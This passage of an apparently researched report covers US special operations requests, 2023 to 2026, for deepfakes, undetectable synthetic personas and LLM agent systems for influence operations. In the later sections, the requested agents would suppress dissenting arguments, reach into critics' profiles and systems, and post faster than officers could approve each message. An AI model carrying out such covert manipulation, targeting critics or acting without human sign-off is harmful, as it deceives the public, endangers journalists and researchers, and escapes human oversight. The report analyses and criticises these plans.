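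These laws would stop SOCOM from aiming a deepfake at people in the United States, but they are much less clear about one aimed at Russia that Americans then see. This could easily happen. According to Brookings, the fake Zelenskyy video moved quickly from the news site to Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte, and then into the global media. As Tramazzo points out, Congress requires the intelligence agencies to notify it about deepfakes aimed at American elections or politics, but only when a foreign entity is behind them. The requirement would therefore not cover an American deepfake that reached Americans by accident.

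### Two proposals for oversight

Because the law leaves so much open, each use has to be judged case by case. A January 2023 Brookings report that Meserole co-wrote proposed a way to do this. On propaganda, it firmly advised democratic governments not to answer an adversary's deepfakes with their own, because their political systems depend more heavily on an informed public. It also advised them not to use deepfakes to divide allies, polarise societies or undermine popular support for an enemy. But the report predicted that democracies would be tempted by narrower uses, such as a fake video of a Russian general ordering his troops away from a besieged Ukrainian city so that aid could enter.

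The proposed "Deepfakes Equities Process" borrows from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses to decide whether to disclose newly discovered software flaws. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a common router would like to keep it secret and use it for spying, but other departments would rather tell the manufacturer because millions of Americans may own the same router. Officials weigh these interests before deciding. For a deepfake, the State Department might object that it would ruin a negotiation, or health officials might object that it would damage trust in a vaccine.

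The analogy holds in the most important respect, because the agency that wants the tool doesn't suffer most of the harm. Brookings gives an example that doesn't involve deepfakes, in which American intelligence reportedly used a vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in the search for bin Laden, damaging trust in later health campaigns. That case also shows the limits of deliberation, because the government seems to have judged that finding bin Laden was worth the risk. The proposal also does not specify who would have the final say, and it concentrates on "high-profile targets". A fake speech by a president would be reviewed, but hundreds of small forgeries aimed at a "local populace", which is closer to what SOCOM described, might not be.

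*Human Subjects Protection in the Era of Deepfakes* (Nishimura, 2023), an article for the legal site Lawfare, dealt with an earlier stage, the development of deepfakes. Aimee Nishimura, a graduate student at the University of Texas, argued that developers need large amounts of data on real people's faces and voices, and that a person can replace a stolen credit card but not a face. She wanted the Pentagon to treat the work as research on human subjects. Developers would then need informed consent from the people in their data, and a review board would check that they had it.

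Nishimura's example was DeepMedia, a company with four Air Force research contracts for deepfake detection and translation. It had trained its detector on data sets containing more than a million faces, images and voices, and it offered public translation apps to which users uploaded their own videos. Nishimura found no published privacy policy for the company or the apps. Her proposal would require the Air Force to see proof that the people in the data knew what they had agreed to. She admitted that the United States could lose access to data that its adversaries use freely, and that this could weaken detection as well as influence operations.

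Nishimura's belief that existing law already required all this is doubtful. She relied on section 980 of Title 10 of the US Code and on the Common Rule, the federal standard for research on people. Section 980 applies to research on a person as an "experimental subject", which does not obviously describe someone whose video a developer copied from YouTube. The Common Rule protects identifiable "private" information, which a public speech is not. It also covers only living people, so it would not cover bin Laden's face.

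Her proposal would work best for paid actors and app users, because a company can ask for their consent. The target of a hostile deepfake will never consent, and making one may require little of their data. The system that Brookings describes, built at Northwestern University, needed 15 to 20 minutes of video from the actor who supplied the words and expressions, but only a good headshot and an audio recording of the target. Once SOCOM moved from developing a deepfake to using it, the Common Rule would probably no longer apply, because it excludes authorised operations in support of defence and intelligence missions.

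## Later requests for synthetic personas and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Deepfakes were still on SOCOM's wish list in August 2025, despite the criticism of March 2023, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025). By then the press had also reported two requests that were more detailed. JSOC wanted software for inventing internet users, and SOCOM wanted agentic AI (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human instruction) to increase the scale of its influence operations.

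### Changes to the announcement

After Amendment 3, SOCOM revised its broad agency announcement four times up to July 2025, as SOCOM's record of changes shows:

| Date posted | What SOCOM changed |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | The laws under which it could make awards |
| 16 November 2023 | "Numerous revisions" to the technology areas |
| 31 October 2024 | Amendment 6: technology areas, closing date, submission instructions and criteria for judging white papers |
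| 28 July 2025 | Amendment 7: "extensive changes", in force from 1 August |

The October 2023 list of laws covers prototypes and "follow-on production" as well as research. A company whose deepfake prototype worked could, in principle, receive a production contract without answering another open call. The announcement has also been extended beyond its original five years. The notice still gives 31 December 2025 as the closing date in one place, but its response deadline is now October 2029.

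SOCOM did not say in its November 2023 notice what the revisions were, and the later notices are no more specific about MISO. They do not show when SOCOM introduced the heading "Advanced Technology Augmentations to Military Information Support Operations", under which it asked for AI agents. Amendment 7 is the most likely source. The Intercept quoted the heading on 25 August 2025, just over three weeks after that amendment took effect, from a document with the same five-to-seven-year horizon. But the article does not name the amendment, and SOCOM could have added the heading in 2023 or 2024.

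The trade press covered the last two amendments without mentioning influence operations. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new ‘collaborative autonomy’ capabilities to tech wish list* described the 2024 changes as a request for drones and other uncrewed vehicles that share data and work together. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* reported a new section on AI in July 2025, including agentic AI, but this too was for uncrewed vehicles.

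### JSOC's request for invented people

On 17 October 2024, two weeks before SOCOM posted Amendment 6, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* described a separate 76-page list of technologies that JSOC wanted. The article opens by naming SOCOM as the buyer, which is true only because JSOC is part of SOCOM.

JSOC asked for software to create "convincing online personas" for social media and other sites. Each persona had to look like a unique person who does not exist. The software had to supply photographs with several expressions, good enough for a government identity document, along with video, audio and backgrounds. It also had to produce "selfie video" in a matching artificial setting, and the result had to be "undetectable by social media algorithms".

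This request goes well beyond the generated portraits in the network that Meta and Twitter removed in 2022. According to The Intercept, the 2024 list expressed interest in software similar to StyleGAN, which the chip company Nvidia released in 2019 and which powered the website This Person Does Not Exist. That site shows a single portrait of a stranger, but a convincing online persona needs the same face to appear over time, with different expressions and in consistent settings.

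The Intercept inferred that the military might also want the video to get personas past identity checks, though JSOC gave a different purpose. Many government services ask applicants to upload a selfie video to prove that they are real.

JSOC's stated purpose was to "gather information from public online forums". SOCOM had wanted its 2023 deepfakes for generating messages, whereas JSOC's purpose is closer to undercover police work. An operator might join a forum for supporters of a militia, say little and read what the members write, without needing to change anyone's mind. Still, reading a public forum rarely requires a talking face. JSOC may have expected its personas to win people's trust in conversation, or it may have had other uses in mind. An operator could also use the same persona to spread propaganda.

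Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, objected that the technology had "no legitimate use cases besides deception". That is too broad for generated faces in general, since a documentary maker can use one to hide a witness's identity. But it fits the personas JSOC specified, which would not work if they were labeled as artificial. The objection does not settle whether it is wrong to deceive members of a terrorist forum. Khlaaf also argued that American use would embolden other militaries. Russia and China had already used deepfake videos and invented users by then, so this argument is stronger for countries that had not started.

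Daniel Byman, a professor of security studies at Georgetown University who sat on a State Department advisory board, saw a conflict within the government. Much of the government depends on the public believing that it tells the truth as far as it knows, while other parts have the job of deceiving people. Besides the charge of hypocrisy, he worried that some Americans would become more suspicious of information from their own government. News of the programme might be enough to cause this, even if no persona ever reached an American.

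### AI agents for influence operations

In the 2023 announcement, SOCOM wanted tools to help MISO staff "craft and direct" messages. In the document reported in August 2025, it wanted software to do much of that work because, it said, online exchanges move too fast for military personnel to keep up. It hoped to use a purpose-built program to "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

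The Intercept quotes SOCOM's request for a system of several agents "with specialized roles", built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The agents would collect posts, analyse the situation and reply with messages that serve MISO objectives. They would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material for friendly messages to cite. If someone tried to "counter or discredit" those messages, the software should be able to get into that person's "profiles, networks, and systems" and use what it found to write a message aimed at them.

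In a campaign against a rival power's plan to lease a foreign port, for example, a local economist might post that the lease would bring jobs. One AI agent could reply to her within seconds, while another writes an article for the first to cite. A third could search her older posts, find frequent complaints about pollution, and draft a message to her about pollution from dredging.

SOCOM also wanted to rehearse campaigns of this kind. Some agents would imitate the skills and personalities of a planning team, and others would stand in for the people the team hoped to influence. SOCOM wanted to extend this to "comprehensive models of entire societies" so planners could test different scenarios. But such a model can only be as good as the information used to build it, and planners would still need to compare its predictions with what real people did.

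Some of the wording is unclear. To "suppress" an argument could mean rebutting it, burying it under hundreds of replies or getting a platform to remove it. Access to a person's "systems" suggests breaking into a computer, although a profile may be public.

The part about critics is the most troubling, because the people who discredit covert propaganda include journalists and researchers. Two American organizations, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, had exposed the fake accounts of 2022. The passages The Intercept quoted contain no exception for such critics.

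### Human oversight and the case for answering in kind

SOCOM had not replied to The Intercept in 2023, but this time its spokesman, Dan Lessard, confirmed in a statement that it was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI require "human oversight and decision-making", that SOCOM's internet-based MISO follows American law and policy, and that it does "not target the American public".

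The promise of oversight is hard to reconcile with the reason for the request. If an officer must approve every reply, the system will be little faster than the staff it is meant to help. If the officer approves only the campaign's aims and checks a sample of posts, the system can work in real time, but it will publish most posts without a human approving them. Lessard did not specify which arrangement SOCOM intended. His assurance about the American public covers only whom SOCOM targets, and Americans can easily read posts written for other audiences.

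William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, which does a lot of research for the Pentagon, defended such systems as necessary. He said that China and Russia were already running large-scale influence campaigns with AI, and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Fenton, then SOCOM's commander, had told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that China was beating the United States in information operations, The Cipher Brief reported.

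The Chinese company GoLaxy is the main example of work that closely resembles SOCOM's request. According to New York Times reports cited by The Intercept, its software can scan social media and quickly write replies that support Beijing's views. The company has run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of Congress.

Marcellino's argument shows that a large response may be necessary, but not that the response must be propaganda. Software can also find fake accounts and trace who runs them. Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein, who warned about GoLaxy in the New York Times, wanted a defensive effort to map and counter such campaigns. Khlaaf thought the distinction between offence and defence meant little here, since a system built to answer an adversary's propaganda could produce propaganda in the same way.

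She also warned that an adversary might turn SOCOM's own system against it, because researchers have shown that outsiders can easily take over or divert AI agents.

*Channeling Augustus*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, goes further than Marcellino. It recommends that the United States use AI agents for offensive information operations abroad, from choosing sources to writing and timing the posts, but insists on ethical limits and rules out any use at home. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), a paper from the Joint Special Operations University, urges special operations forces to build AI into their doctrine, including "deepfake counter-messaging". The phrase could mean responding to an enemy's deepfakes or using deepfakes to counter enemy messaging.

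Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official now at Georgetown University, thought the level of concern should depend on the target. He would not worry much if foreign soldiers expected a helicopter raid on Wednesday when the raid was coming by boat on Tuesday. His example is much closer to the wartime deceptions that Tramazzo defended than to a system that argues with civilians and models whole societies.

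### Whether AI propaganda persuades anyone

Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, doubted that any of this would work. He said Russia had already used AI to automate influence operations and the results were "not very good". American campaigns had also fared badly, and he thought AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective". He particularly worried about officers who know little about a country and ask a chatbot what its people think, because the answers are likely to reflect what the officers already believe.

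The evidence available in 2025 on how well AI-generated propaganda works was mixed. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Iranian, Chinese and Russian groups had used its tools for covert campaigns, none of them particularly successful. But a 2024 study in the journal PNAS Nexus, also cited by The Intercept, found that text from language models was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real foreign propaganda.

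Both findings could be right, because a text can persuade someone who reads it in a study and still fail online, where most people scroll past it. The study suggests that weak writing need not limit such campaigns, and finding an audience may be harder than writing persuasively.

SOCOM's agents would reply directly to people's posts, which might attract more attention than slanted articles do, but people may not answer a stranger. Hardly anyone responded to the fake accounts of 2022. AI can produce far more replies at little cost, but they would not persuade anyone if people ignored them.

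### Official warnings from 2023 to 2026

American officials kept warning about deepfakes while these requests were public. In September 2023, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called synthetic media "a growing challenge for all users of modern technology and communications", The Intercept reported. In January 2024, the State Department announced an international framework against "foreign state information manipulation". In a press release, the department accused authoritarian governments of using it to "shred the fabric of free and democratic societies". The framework's title limits it to foreign states, so it did not commit the Pentagon to anything.

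JSOC's request conflicted with the work of another part of the Pentagon. In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies to help combat deepfakes and called them "a significant threat to the Department of Defense". JSOC wanted personas that no platform could detect, so a company that met this requirement would have shown how to evade the kind of detector the Defense Innovation Unit was trying to buy.

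In August 2026 SOCOM's own commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, who had previously led JSOC, warned about AI-enabled deception, as Tucker (2026) reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* for the defence news site Defense One. InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Tucker's article, adds that pranksters had used AI on Bradley's headquarters. Bradley was also concerned that hostile AI agents might secretly alter the information in American intelligence systems. He mainly feared that soldiers could no longer trust their data, which is a different problem from the one senators had raised in 2018 and 2019. Convincing forgeries cause both problems, and the tools that SOCOM and JSOC had requested would add to the supply.

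By then Washington was paying less attention to foreign influence campaigns. InternetUA reported that former State Department officials blamed changed political priorities, and that units monitoring such campaigns, including at the FBI and the foreign aid agency USAID, had become weaker. This left the United States less able to detect other countries' propaganda while SOCOM was trying to automate its own.

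### Contracts, budgets and use

There is no known public record of an award for the deepfakes, the personas or the influence agents. The nearest contract came from a different Pentagon office, the Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate. In January 2024, it awarded $2,326,937 to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory for models to improve understanding of target audiences and help develop messages for the Pentagon's "influence activities". The work resembles the audience research SOCOM requested in 2023, but the award notice doesn't mention deepfakes, personas or agents.

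SOCOM's published budget gives little sign of a large programme either. Its 2026 slides for industry list $14 million for the area covering weapons and other effects in fiscal year 2026, about $2 million less than in 2022. The slides divide this area into offensive cyber operations, electromagnetic warfare, and kinetic and non-kinetic attack. Influence work could come under "non-kinetic attack", but it has no line of its own.

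Later calls to industry are also less explicit about propaganda than the one reported in August 2025. In December 2025, SOCOM (2025) asked companies for information on agentic AI "modular capabilities" for special operations forces. A summary by the procurement site Bid Banana (2025) mentions decision support, mission planning and coordination between agents, but not propaganda. In February 2026, SOCOM (2026) opened a two-year route for buying commercial technology, with 12 areas of interest that include seabed warfare, body armour and AI agents in headsets. None mentions MISO or influence operations, though SOCOM can add areas in later calls.

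However, SOCOM was still asking for AI to support information operations, including MISO and military deception, on a general list of wanted technologies that was online in June 2026. The examples it gave were mostly about detecting and defeating drones, roadside bombs and radio signals.

There is also no public evidence that American forces have used any of the requested systems. The fake accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022, and those that spread doubts about China's vaccine, were in use before SOCOM added deepfakes to its announcement. The lack of a public contract is weaker evidence that no purchase took place than it would be for a radio or a vehicle, because JSOC's missions are secret and a supplier of undetectable personas would have good reason not to publicize the sale.
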